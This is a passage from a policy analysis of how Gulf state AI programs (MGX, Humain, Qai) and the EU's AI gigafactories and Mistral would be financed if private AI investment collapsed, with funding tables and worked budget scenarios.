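The Middle East Institute notes that AI deals with the Gulf bring capital into the American AI industry and tie the region to American technology. Washington would value that capital more if other investors had left. Saudi Arabia's experience also suggests that a large customer can get better terms. The kingdom has kept Huawei in its 5G network despite years of American pressure, and has so far avoided the kind of break with Chinese suppliers that Microsoft required of G42. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* suggests the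 size of the Saudi relationship as a possible reason but does not settle the question.

A chip maker that badly needs a sale still can't sell without an export license, and the officials who grant licenses may care more about China than about Nvidia's revenue. The Atlantic Council calls the Gulf's capital "one answer, though not yet a complete one" to American control. Saudi Arabia and the UAE also weaken their own position by competing, building separate infrastructure when they could be buying chips together.

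Some of the Gulf's bargaining power might disappear in a bust. INSS cites the region's spare electricity as a source of this bargaining power, while much of the world is heading for shortages. If private companies stopped building data centers, those shortages would ease, and American developers would have less reason to put their chips in Abu Dhabi.

Almost no country could achieve complete independence in AI. Even the Pentagon got into a lawsuit with an American AI supplier over acceptable uses of its technology, which ORF Middle East treats as a warning to states with far less power. Drawing on India and the UAE, *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi 2026) concludes that full sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they don't have to simply depend on the United States or China. They could, for example, pool their purchases to build a "third stack" of open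 models and varied hardware. Stanford FSI's workshop summary, *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, considers that viable only if a coalition of middle powers agrees on common standards for buying AI.

Most of this makes dependence easier to bear but doesn't end it. That may be enough for a government that wants reliable AI services. Dependence matters more for frontier share, because if Washington can cut off a program's chips, it can also decide how close that program gets to the frontier.

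### The questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions, each of which evidence can answer.

1. **Does the money last?** The test is what governments and their funds actually pay into their own programs after private investment falls. Announcements don't count, and neither do shares in American companies. If payments fall as steeply as private spending does, the argument from shared exposure is right.

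2. **Do the chips arrive?** Licenses set an upper limit, so the number to watch is how many chips are installed and running. The UAE received its first advanced Nvidia shipment about a year after it agreed an AI partnership with Washington. If money lasts but chips don't arrive, the state share of investment can rise while the state share of compute barely moves. Easier American terms during a bust would be evidence that buyers had gained bargaining power.

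3. **Can the programs build frontier models?** This requires comparing their models with the best private ones on the same tests, and checking whether they trained those models themselves or adapted someone else's. Publications are a poor substitute, since wider participation in AI research doesn't by itself produce frontier capability, as ORF Middle East observes.

4. **Does it matter for safety who builds them?** One can compare the developers' frontier safety frameworks, meaning their published rules for testing models for severe dangers and for what they will do if a test finds them. One can also check whether they follow those rules when a launch is due, and whether anyone outside the company or government can stop a release.

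## Whether Gulf states would keep paying

Gulf governments pay for AI from yearly budgets, which rely on oil and gas exports, and from the savings in their sovereign wealth funds. An AI bust would mainly hurt the savings, while a fall in oil prices would mainly hurt the budgets. The richest Gulf states could probably keep their own AI programs going through either. Saudi Arabia would find it harder, and by the fall of 2026 it was already pushing its AI company to find money elsewhere.

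Alexander puts the Gulf states' savings at over $5 trillion and calculates that the six countries sent $313 billion of capital abroad in 2024. But that money went to every kind of investment, and it was less than half of what the four American hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026.

A good part of the savings is in American shares. In November 2025, public and private investors from Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the UAE held $860 billion of them, according to US Treasury data that Alexander cites. A 30% fall would cost these investors $258 billion on paper. That exceeds the $158 billion in budget surpluses that the International Monetary Fund, before the war with Iran, expected the UAE to run over five years. Whether such a loss would reduce funding for an AI program depends on how each state gets its cash.

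### Abu Dhabi: Mubadala, MGX and G42

Mubadala, the main state fund behind Abu Dhabi's AI companies, reported in its annual results that it had $385 billion in assets at the end of 2025. It invested $39 billion that year and took in $38 billion in proceeds, so it pays for nearly all its new investments by cashing in older ones.

A bust would interrupt this cycle, because companies are harder to sell when markets are down. If Mubadala's proceeds fell by half, to $19 billion, it would need another $20 billion a year to keep investing at its 2025 pace. About 20% of its assets, or $77 billion, are in public markets, according to Asia Asset Management's *Abu Dhabi wealth fund Mubadala's assets grow 17% in 2025* (2026). If these lost 30% of their value, they would be worth $54 billion, enough to cover the shortfall for more than two and a half years. The fund could also borrow, or ask the government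 for money.

About 44% of Mubadala's assets, or $169 billion, are in North America, against 24% in the UAE. Its exposure to AI there is smaller, since its recent American deals also include a pharmaceutical contractor, an insurance broker and a sports and entertainment group. If a fifth of the North American assets were in AI and lost half their value, the fund would lose $17 billion, or a little over 4% of its total. Its assets grew by about $56 billion in 2025, so it could absorb such a loss fairly easily.

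MGX is far more exposed. Its first fund, which closed on July 1, 2026, is a better guide to the money it can use than its $100 billion target. Quartz (2026) put the fund's total at $49 billion, and The National (2026) reported that this was above the original $45 billion target and that the fund had invested in 14 companies.

The investors came from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, points out that Abu Dhabi had not relied on outsiders for MGX before. Investors in a fund like this normally make a binding commitment and pay when the manager finds something to buy, so the $49 billion is committed but only partly spent. A bust wouldn't release the investors from their commitments, but it could make a second fund much harder to raise, and MGX would then have to rely on Abu Dhabi again.

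Larger sums are harder to interpret. In September 2026 Abu Dhabi's financial center, ADGM, announced that it was home to more than $100 billion of AI capital. *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?* (Dina, 2026) points out that the announcement described the money both as deployed and as held, and that one fund made up half of it. Adding this figure to MGX's would probably count the same money twice.

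#### What MGX owns

Gulf funds don't publish the size of their individual investments, so the exposure has to be pieced together from funding rounds:

- **OpenAI:** MGX has added to its original stake five times, most recently as a co-leader of a $122 billion round, according to Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's second board meeting of 2026* (2026).
- **Anthropic:** MGX co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026, EnterpriseAM reports, and took part in a $65 billion round in May.
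- **xAI:** MGX invested before SpaceX bought the company.
- **Databricks:** MGX co-led a $5 billion round in August 2026 that valued this data and AI software company at $190 billion, according to Combs (2026), in *UAE's MGX co-leads Databricks strategic funding round*.
- **Aligned Data Centers:** MGX was among the buyers in October 2025.

*From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX gained $20 billion when Anthropic went public in November. In February, Bloomberg Law's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) had reported that MGX was in talks to invest only hundreds of millions of dollars. A $20 billion gain nine months later suggests that MGX ended up with a much larger stake. Unless MGX has since sold the shares, a bust could wipe out much of the gain.

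Alexander thinks a bust would hurt Gulf investors less than others because they bought early. MGX first invested in OpenAI in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion, then again at $300 billion and in the 2026 round at about $830 billion. If OpenAI's value fell to $625 billion, half the valuation it sought in December 2026, the first stake would still be worth four times what MGX paid and the second about twice, while the 2026 stake would have lost a quarter of its value. These figures ignore the new shares issued in between. MGX probably invested more in the later rounds, which were far bigger, so buying early may protect it less than Alexander expects.

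#### The Mubadala chief's pleasant winter

Asked in his November interview whether an AI winter was coming, Mubadala chief Khaldoon Al Mubarak said yes, but that it "could be a nice pleasant winter", Stanciuc reports. Al Mubarak, who considers compute scarcer than capital, was not worried about energy and found access to capital acceptable.

If he is right, Abu Dhabi has more money for AI than it can turn into working chips. A mild bust might then help it, because private buyers would order fewer chips and leave more for others. But although access to capital is acceptable in November 2026, it may not be in a real bust.

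#### Money for AI at home

MGX invests mostly in American companies, so much of the money for Abu Dhabi's own program comes through other channels. G42 and MGX own Khazna, which operates most of the UAE's data centers. Abu Dhabi's government also plans to spend $3.5 billion between 2025 and 2027 on making its services "AI-native", including 200 AI projects. That sum is small, but it doesn't depend on private investors, and it gives local AI companies a paying customer.

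G42's spending is less secure. In early September 2026 it was considering raising billions of dollars from outside investors, and had held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Analysts quoted in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) think G42 mainly wants secure access to chips. Whatever its motive, if G42 brings in private shareholders, it will also take on their reasons to stop spending.

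### Saudi Arabia: Humain looks for other money

The crown prince launched Humain in May 2025, and PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025) presented it as a company that would both operate and invest across the AI industry. Humain took over ALLaM, an Arabic language model that a government agency had developed. PIF, which has about $900 billion in assets, paid for most of Humain's early growth.

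That October, Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said he wanted to list the company's shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029. The same month, PIF and Aramco signed a non-binding outline agreement for Aramco, the national oil company, to buy a large minority stake in Humain. Humain also announced partnerships with American companies, including a $5 billion one with Amazon, and planned a $10 billion fund to invest in AI companies around the world.

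By September 2026 the kingdom was limiting its spending. Kurt Davis Jr, who advises on corporate finance in the region, told Hancock that PIF had made clear that the companies it owns must rely less on state money. Humain began to prepare its stock market listing, although Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) found no firm date or size. Davis thought the timing was a problem because, if Humain lists by 2029, it will be asking public investors to buy in when most of its construction costs are still to come.

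Humain was also looking for $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for a data center fund. According to unnamed sources in Al-Eqtisadiah's *هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات* (2026), the fund would help pay for 250 megawatts of capacity that Humain is building with the Saudi technology company Al Moammar Information Systems. The project could eventually grow to 1 gigawatt.

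The largest confirmed payment came from Aramco. On November 1, 2026, PIF and Aramco announced that Aramco had acquired 49% of Humain, leaving PIF with 51%. Their full joint statement is in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). Aramco is contributing about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets. The cash goes to Humain, not PIF. The cash alone would value Humain at about $5.3 billion. The real price is higher, but outsiders cannot calculate it because the value of the other assets is undisclosed, according to *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN* (Blake, 2026).

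A week later Humain signed two loans worth up to $667 million with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund (Infra). According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million is for AI chips that would use about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million is for substations and power lines that could serve 1 gigawatt.

These loans show how long it can take for announced financing to be signed. In January 2026, Infra and Humain had announced financing of up to 4.5 billion riyals ($1.2 billion) at Davos. The agreement was non-binding, although Alexander describes the sum as financing already provided for Humain's first 250 megawatts. Ten months later, signed loans amounted to just over half of that sum, and the part for chips covered a tenth of the 250 megawatts.

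In November, Humain replaced some of PIF's money with money from Aramco and Infra, which the Saudi state also controls. This should protect Humain if private investors leave, but Aramco earns its money from oil, so Humain now depends more on the oil price.

PIF has reduced some of its exposure by selling its shares in Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Alexander. But Saudi Arabia has also bought new stakes, including 1.2% of xAI for $3 billion in January 2026, which is more than the cash Aramco is putting into Humain this year.

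#### 1.9 or 3 gigawatts

Humain's 2030 targets differ between sources. In September 2026 Hancock reported a plan for 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. In their statement two months later, PIF and Aramco gave a target of 3 gigawatts of AI data center capacity by 2030.

The two figures may measure different things. A data center needs power for cooling and other equipment as well as for its computers. Gulf data centers use an average of 1.8 times as much electricity as the computers inside them, compared with 1.54 times globally. Three gigawatts is about 1.6 times 1.9 gigawatts, so the smaller figure could be the power for the computers and the larger one the power for the whole site. But new AI data centers usually have a lower ratio than this, and neither Humain nor its owners have offered this explanation. The owners may instead have raised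 the target because of Aramco's computing assets. The 3-gigawatt figure is more recent and comes from the two shareholders, so it is the better one to hold Humain to.

Both targets far exceed existing capacity. According to official data, all the data centers in Saudi Arabia, including those of other companies, had a total capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026, up from 68 megawatts in 2021.

Humain's plans would also cost far more than the funding identified so far. Alexander estimates that 1 gigawatt costs $10–20 billion or more, so 3 gigawatts would cost at least $30–60 billion. Aramco's cash and the two loans come to about $3.3 billion, or 5–11% of that. The planned $2.5 billion fund would raise the total to 10–19%. PIF will presumably pay more, and some tenants, such as the unnamed American customer for whom Humain is setting aside 50 megawatts, may also contribute money. But Humain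 can't reach 3 gigawatts without a lot of capital it hasn't yet raised, and a bust would make that capital much harder to find.

### Qatar: a large announcement and a damaged gas industry

Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), launched Qai in December 2025. The $20 billion announced for Qai's venture with Brookfield would pay for several gigawatts of data centers, but it includes both partners' money. Blake mentions a separate national fund of $2.5 billion, which is probably a better guide to what the state itself intends to pay.

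QIA has also bought into American developers. It joined xAI's late-2024 funding round, along with Oman's state fund and a Saudi prince's holding company, as Fortune (2026) reported. It invested in Anthropic in 2025, after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dropped an earlier objection to taking money from undemocratic countries. Amodei told staff that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money.

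The table shows how much of the money in the three countries is firm. Announced sums include targets and non-binding agreements, while committed sums are those in a signed contract or a closed fund.

| Company | Announced | Committed | Spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | More than $100 billion in assets | $49 billion in its first fund | Stakes in 14 companies by July 2026, mostly of undisclosed size |
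| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | $10 billion venture fund, $2.5 billion data center fund | $2.6 billion in cash from Aramco during 2026, up to $667 million in loans | Unclear |
| Qai (Qatar) | $20 billion with Brookfield, $2.5 billion national fund | Unclear | Unclear |

MGX has by far the most committed money, but it has invested much of it in American companies. Humain and Qai, the two companies that are supposed to build at home, have much less money that is certain to arrive.

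### What the Iran war did

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and within hours Iran retaliated against all six Gulf states. On the second day, an Iranian drone hit an Amazon data center in Dubai, the first military attack on a hyperscale cloud company. The strike caused fires, and the sprinklers flooded parts of the building. Nearby strikes disrupted a second site in Dubai and one in Bahrain. The attacks impaired two of Amazon's three groups of data centers in the UAE, causing outages at major banks and payment companies. Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East.

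Data centers in the Gulf will cost more as a result. Operators may need drone defenses, stronger buildings or underground sites, and insurance could become more expensive. In September, *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year* (Martin, 2026) reported that Humain was hardening its data centers. Alexander thinks the war could favor Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, where the kingdom has planned a 1.5-gigawatt site at Neom, as far from Iran as it can build.

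The war affected public finances very unevenly, mainly because some Gulf states depend more than others on the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow waterway that most Gulf oil exports pass through. While the strait was too dangerous to use, Kuwait could not export any crude oil. Saudi Arabia, which can send oil by pipeline to the Red Sea, lost about a third of its exports. Iranian strikes also knocked out a fifth of Qatar's capacity to produce liquefied natural gas, and repairs will take at least three years.

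In March 2026 Alexander roughly forecast how this would affect that year's budgets. Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar would have sizeable deficits. Saudi Arabia had expected a deficit of about 6% of GDP before the war, and the war might not change it much. The UAE had been running a large surplus and might keep one. These forecasts depended on how long the strait stayed closed and how high oil prices went, so the ranking of the countries is more reliable than the amounts.

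Gulf AI funding continued, at least where it can be traced. Three weeks into the war, MGX confirmed that it would join OpenAI's funding round, and by the time Alexander finished the paper, no Gulf state had announced that it was cancelling a domestic AI project. MGX closed its $49 billion fund in July. Humain insisted in September that its schedule was on track, and Aramco's deal closed in November.

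This is the best evidence that Gulf states would keep paying under pressure. They had just suffered attacks on their cities and lost export income, and some leaders became more determined to invest in AI because the war showed the danger of relying on oil. However, AI companies were still gaining value for most of that time, so MGX and its partners had good financial reasons to continue. The war therefore doesn't show whether Gulf states would keep paying if their AI investments lost value while their oil income was also suffering.

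### A bust with high oil prices

An AI bust could easily coincide with high oil prices. Expensive oil raises inflation, central banks respond with higher interest rates, and borrowing becomes harder for the companies that build American data centers. Alexander warned in the spring that the war might have this effect.

A hypothetical Gulf state exports 5 million barrels of oil a day and receives the full price. Its budget, which includes $10 billion a year for AI, balances when oil costs $85 a barrel. Its sovereign wealth fund has $100 billion in shares that it can sell quickly. Each $10 change in the oil price changes the state's revenue by about $18 billion a year.

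Now suppose the shares lose 40% of their value in an AI bust while oil rises to $100 a barrel. The fund is $40 billion poorer on paper, but the government has a surplus of about $27 billion after paying for its AI program, so the fund doesn't need to sell anything. The state could use the surplus to buy chips and data centers from struggling companies.

Alexander expects Gulf funds to go "bargain hunting" in a bust, as they did when markets crashed in 2020. They bought that year even though oil prices had also collapsed. Whether such purchases would help the Gulf's own AI programs depends on what the funds buy. If MGX bought cheap OpenAI shares, Abu Dhabi would own more of an American frontier company, but its own AI program would have no more chips than before.

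High prices help only countries that can export. If fighting pushed oil to $120 but cut the invented state's exports by a third, the state would earn less than it did at $85 and run a deficit of about $9 billion. It would need a price of about $128 to balance its budget. Among the real Gulf states, Saudi Arabia would be one of the better placed because of its pipeline, while Kuwait could earn nothing from oil at any price if the strait were closed. Qatar would also gain less than usual until it repairs its gas plants.

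### A bust in a recession

In a recession, factories, airlines and drivers use less oil, and its price usually falls. If it dropped to $55 a barrel while the invented state's shares again lost 40% of their value, the government would have a deficit of $55 billion. The shares it could sell quickly would be worth $60 billion, enough to cover the deficit for only a little over a year.

Cancelling the AI program would save $10 billion, less than a fifth of what the government needs. The government would have to borrow or cut other spending anyway, so it could protect AI. If it instead cut everything by a third, the program would shrink to about $6.7 billion and be unlikely to catch up with anyone, whatever happened to its share.

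The UAE could probably pay for its program even then. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a fund that has so far played a small part in AI, has about $1.2 trillion in assets, and the emirate has few citizens to support. At $20 billion per gigawatt, the 5-gigawatt data center campus planned for Abu Dhabi would cost $100 billion, about a twelfth of the fund's assets. Abu Dhabi might still decide that a half-empty campus wasn't worth finishing.

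Saudi Arabia would be in the most trouble. It has more citizens to support, and it was already running a deficit when the war began. In a recession, PIF would have less to spend, Aramco would earn less from oil, and Humain would have to find investors for its stock market listing and data center fund in a terrible market. While AI investment was still booming, the kingdom told its companies to rely less on state money, which suggests it would cut their funding further in a recession. Humain would probably survive because its failure would hurt the kingdom's prestige, but it would be very unlikely to reach 3 gigawatts by 2030.

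Qatar would fall in between. It has large savings and few citizens, but its gas income would drop just as it was paying for repairs. Since it has barely begun to build, it could postpone most of Qai's plans without abandoning half-finished projects.

A larger bust would be more likely to lower oil prices. A mild repricing of AI companies might barely affect the world economy or oil demand, but the hyperscalers would keep building and Gulf programs would gain little ground. A bust deep enough to stop the hyperscalers would destroy far more wealth and could well cause a recession, which would reduce the Gulf states' oil income just when they had their best chance to catch up.

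## Whether the EU's gigafactories and Mistral could go on without private investors

The EU's planned AI gigafactories couldn't go ahead if every private investor left, whereas Abu Dhabi could still pay for a data center from its own savings. The companies that win the EU contracts have to build the sites with their own or borrowed money, and governments start paying only once the chips are running. Mistral is safer for now because it raised €3 billion in September 2026, before the sell-off, but most of the investors it named are private too.

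### What the EU has offered

On July 30, 2026, EuroHPC JU, the EU body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, invited companies to bid for up to seven gigafactories. Its *Tender Specifications* (2026) require at least 100,000 chips only at three large sites, and only once they reach full size, though news reports often give that minimum for every gigafactory. The other four are medium sites, and all seven would grow in two phases.

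| | Each medium site | Each large site | All seven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum chips in phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Minimum chips at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Minimum power at full size | 120 MW | 150 MW | 930 MW |
| EU money for phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| Further EU money for phase 2, at most | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |
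| EU and national money together, at most | €1 billion | €2 billion | €10 billion |

The tender counts chips in H100 equivalents, so a newer chip that does the work of three H100s counts as three. By this measure, JUPITER, a German supercomputer, has about 24,000. A medium gigafactory would open at about JUPITER's size and later triple. Together, all seven sites at full size would need slightly less power than the 1 gigawatt planned for Stargate UAE.

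JUPITER is the most powerful of the EU's existing "AI factories", which are smaller centers attached to public supercomputers. There are 19 of them in 16 countries, and EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026) puts the investment in them at €2.6 billion. EU programs and national governments fund EuroHPC JU, so a private bust would do these centers little direct harm. They are useful to researchers and startups, but even JUPITER has only about a quarter of the chips planned for one large gigafactory.

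### How much of the €30 billion is firm

The EU expects the gigafactories to attract about €30 billion. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*, up to €10 billion would come from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors. No investor has promised the private share.

Most of the public money isn't committed either. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reported that only about €1 billion was committed. That is the EU's contribution to phase 1, and national governments have to match it, which brings the committed public total to about €2 billion. Spread over five years, this would be about €400 million a year. The four American hyperscalers spent roughly five times that annual amount every day in the third quarter of 2026.

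The other €4 billion of EU money depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Member states had not agreed on that budget when the call opened, as Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) pointed out. The sum is indicative in the tender, and the contracts commit the EU only to phase 1. If the next budget provides less, national governments will have less to match, so the gigafactories could lose two euros for every euro the EU cuts.

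Some governments have also been slow to secure their share of the phase 1 funding. All bids were originally due on November 12. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now sets deadlines of December 3 for large sites and February 4, 2027, for medium ones. EuroHPC JU gave medium sites the extra time so that countries could finish their national budgets and submit their commitments. France, by contrast, promised on the day of the launch to order €100 million of computing capacity from any winning French site, the exact amount needed to match the EU's phase 1 funding for a medium gigafactory.

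EuroHPC JU expects to choose the winners in early 2027. The winners then have up to 18 months from signing to open their sites, and Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target. The medium sites may well open a few months later because their deadline is later. Phase 2 allows another 12 months for expansion, so full-size gigafactories are unlikely before 2029. A private bust that began in 2027 would hit these projects during construction, when they need the most money and have no customers.

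### Who wants to build them

Stan counts 76 expressions of interest in the gigafactories before the formal call, when it cost nothing to take part. A formal bid requires partners who will invest billions, and it has been harder to keep those partners together.

Five countries (Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain) are backing bids for the three large sites. Spain's is the best documented. In June its government approved €719 million for a gigafactory at Móra la Nova in Catalonia, according to TIC's en la Web's *719 millones para la gigafactoría* (2026), a blog post based on an El País report. The Spanish state holds 47.99% of the company behind the bid and the Catalan government 1%. Telefónica, Banco Santander and the construction group ACS hold 15.67% each, and the software company Multiverse Computing the remaining 4%. Private shareholders therefore have a narrow majority, although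 the state is by far the largest single owner.

The Spanish bid seems to have had little time to spare. In September, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) described it as far from meeting the EU's deadlines. Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026) reported that the Catalan government approved the sale of more than 132,000 square meters of land for the site in mid-November, about two weeks before bids were due.

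A German consortium assembled by the construction company Hochtief had worse trouble, losing Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos, according to a Handelsblatt report that Seyfferth (2026) summarized in *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium*. The news came out just as the deadline for large sites passed. It would be wrong to blame falling AI shares without knowing why the two companies left, and Hochtief may have bid with other partners. Still, it lost the companies that knew how to run such a site and find customers for it.

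Nokia, Telia (telecoms), Skeleton (energy storage) and two neoclouds, Nscale and Verda, plan a joint bid, AI Gigafactory Northern, for the medium sites. Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reports that it would link sites in Finland, Estonia and Latvia with one in Sweden that the partners haven't chosen yet. Nokia would supply the network, and Nscale and Verda the platforms for training and running models. Lenders were already wary of neoclouds, so a bust might well hurt Nscale and Verda, two of the five partners, before construction began.

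### What half the private money would buy

Seven sites for €30 billion would average about €4.3 billion each, in line with the tender's estimate of at least €4–5 billion. If private investors provided only €10 billion, half of what the EU expects, and governments still spent their full €10 billion, the total of €20 billion would pay for four or five average sites.

But governments can't spend their money that way under the current rules. At each site, the EU will pay for computing time worth at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. National governments match this, which brings the public share to about a third. Companies have to cover the other two thirds, as well as the buildings, electricity and staff. At this ratio, €10 billion of private money would bring in only €5 billion of public money, and the combined €15 billion would pay for three or four sites.

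The builders also have to raise the entire €4.3 billion up front, because governments pay over the five years after a site opens. Banks would normally lend against the government contracts, but they might not if capital markets closed, particularly if they doubted that the site would ever open. Without such loans, €10 billion of private money would build only two average sites.

| If private investors provide €10 billion | Money available for construction | Average sites |
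| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments pay €10 billion in advance, whatever happens | €20 billion | 4.7 |
| Governments pay a third for each site, and banks lend against their contracts | €15 billion | 3.5 |
| Governments pay a third for each site, and banks refuse to lend | €10 billion | 2.3 |

These figures are for full-size sites, but a bust might instead leave Europe with more sites that never grow beyond phase 1. A medium site has to spend about €590 million on equipment, and a large one about €1.2 billion, to receive all of the EU's phase 1 money. The total for all seven is €5.9 billion. Half of the expected private money would cover this even if banks lent nothing, with about €4 billion left for buildings and other costs. The EU could then open seven gigafactories, as promised, but with 220,000 chips between them instead of 600,000.

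That might suit hospitals and universities across the continent, but it would do less for Europe's share of the leading models, because each site would have only 25,000 to 40,000 chips. A single site with all 220,000 would be far more useful for training a leading model. Under the call, however, EuroHPC JU expects the gigafactories to be in at least seven countries.

### What happens to the public money if a site fails

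Public customers start paying for a gigafactory's services only after the site has passed a technical audit, so a gigafactory that never opens gets nothing from them. After the audit, the builder can claim payment each quarter for the services it delivered. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the regulation behind the gigafactories, adopted in January 2026, would have let governments contribute directly to the cost of the equipment. The tender instead uses the other permitted method, a promise to buy computing time later.

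The promise is meant to reassure private investors, and in normal times it should. If the builder goes bankrupt halfway, taxpayers haven't paid for an empty hall. In a bust, though, the same arrangement cuts public spending just as private spending falls, which is the opposite of the counter-cyclical spending that is supposed to help state-backed programs catch up.

National commitments also lapse easily. In answers to possible bidders before the call, EuroHPC JU explained that a government owes nothing if none of the winning sites is in its country, although it may choose to buy computing time at a site elsewhere. A builder that fails to complete its project would probably face penalties or lose its contract, but neither would get the gigafactory built. EuroHPC JU may keep a reserve list of good bids that narrowly lost, but in a bust those bidders would also struggle to find investors.

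Cheaper chips would also reduce the public contribution. A large site has to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment to get the full €1 billion from the EU. If a crash halved chip prices, the same chips would cost about €2.9 billion, and the EU would pay at most €500 million. The builder would still be better off, because its own costs would halve too. If it could find the money, it could instead spend the full €5.9 billion on twice as many chips and keep the whole contribution.

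Governments have several ways to rescue a project:

- They could pay for equipment directly. The regulation already allows this, but EuroHPC JU would have to write a new call, and the EU's 17% limit would remain.
- A national government could pay more than the EU does. EU rules on state aid, which restrict subsidies to companies, would apply to the extra money.
- They could become shareholders, as Spain has. Public investment banks may join a consortium too.

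Spain's approach is the quickest because a company can spend its shareholders' capital during construction. If all of the €719 million is for the state's 47.99% stake, the company would have about €1.5 billion in capital. That is about a third of what a gigafactory costs, so the company would still need to borrow a lot. The state's stake also means that some of the "private" €20 billion is already public money, so the plan depends a little less on private investors than the official split suggests.

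### Who would rent the rest of the chips

Even a finished gigafactory could fail for lack of customers. If an average site spreads its €4.3 billion cost over five years, it has to earn about €860 million a year, plus enough to pay for power and staff. Governments would provide at most about €290 million of the €860 million. Commercial customers would have to cover the other €570 million and all the running costs. Bidders have to show that such customers exist, but a letter of intent is enough, and a company that signs one can still decide not to buy.

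Open Future argues that the customers big enough to fill a gigafactory are likely to be the American technology companies that Europe wants to depend on less. The tender explicitly allows hyperscalers as large early customers, and its sovereignty rules may not apply to the services they sell from a gigafactory. The Commission's own assessment found that European data center operators already often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts pay back the investment sooner.

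How much this matters depends on the kind of bust. If capital markets closed while customers kept paying for AI, a hyperscaler with enough income might rent chips in Spain or Finland instead of building its own site. The gigafactory would survive, but much of its compute would serve an American company, so counting all of it as European would exaggerate Europe's share. If demand for AI collapsed, hyperscalers would have idle chips of their own and no reason to rent more.

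Governments could reserve some capacity for large training runs, but their rights are limited. The tender calls for operators to make their "best efforts" to give the public buyers one undivided block of chips for exceptionally heavy work, such as training a large model. If paying a third of the equipment cost secured a third of the chips, that block would have about 33,000 H100 equivalents at a large site. It would be bigger than JUPITER, but two-thirds of the site's chips would remain outside the public share.

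Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, wrote before the call that the gigafactories looked more like a subsidy for private business than the public computing centers the EU usually funds. That is about right for judging the effect of a private bust, because the gigafactories are private projects with a government as an important customer, while the 19 AI factories belong to a public program that private companies can use.

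### Who owns Mistral

Mistral already exists and has cash, so it is well ahead of any gigafactory. The company announced in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, which it called the largest equity funding round ever completed by a European technology company.

Samsung Electronics led the round with two co-leads. One was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the EU backs but the private investment firm EQT manages. The other was PSG Equity, a private investor that already held shares. Luxembourg invested for the first time. Bpifrance invested again, as did Belfius, a bank that Belgium nationalized in 2011.

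Apart from these public investors, the long list of participants is private and largely American. It includes Nvidia, Salesforce's investment arm, the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed, and funds that BlackRock manages. Mistral didn't disclose how much each investor paid. But the €3 billion bought at most about 14% of the company, so the public investors' new shares must add up to less than that, though their older holdings may be larger.

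Mistral is therefore state-backed in a much weaker sense than Humain, which the Saudi state controls through PIF and Aramco. European governments own part of Mistral, buy from it and promote it as part of their technology policy, but none could order it to train another model in a bust. France would have strong political reasons to rescue Mistral, but its small stake wouldn't oblige it to invest more.

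Some of Mistral's private investors may stay longer than a venture capital firm would. ASML led the previous round and Samsung this one, and both are industrial companies that may want Mistral's technology as well as a profit. But if orders for AI chips collapsed, ASML, Samsung and Nvidia would all lose income just when Mistral needed their money.

### Which of Mistral's money would survive a bust

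The €3 billion is the safest part because Mistral has already raised it. The amount is much less than the $119.5 billion that Anthropic raised in November, but Mistral sold shares recently and can wait a while before it needs to sell more.

How long Mistral can go without new investors depends on its losses and debts. It gave no revenue figure when it announced the round, so the size of the round is little guide to how long the money will last. Mistral also has to repay the $830 million loan for its data center near Paris, equal to roughly a quarter of the new money. A hypothetical developer with €3 billion in cash that spends €1.5 billion a year more than it earns could last two years without new investors. If it also had to repay €700 million to its banks during that time, it would run out of cash after about a year and a half.

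The data center makes Mistral less dependent on cloud companies, but it also makes it harder for Mistral to cut spending. A developer that rents its chips can rent fewer when money is short, while one that borrowed to buy them must still repay the bank and would get little for selling them in a bust.

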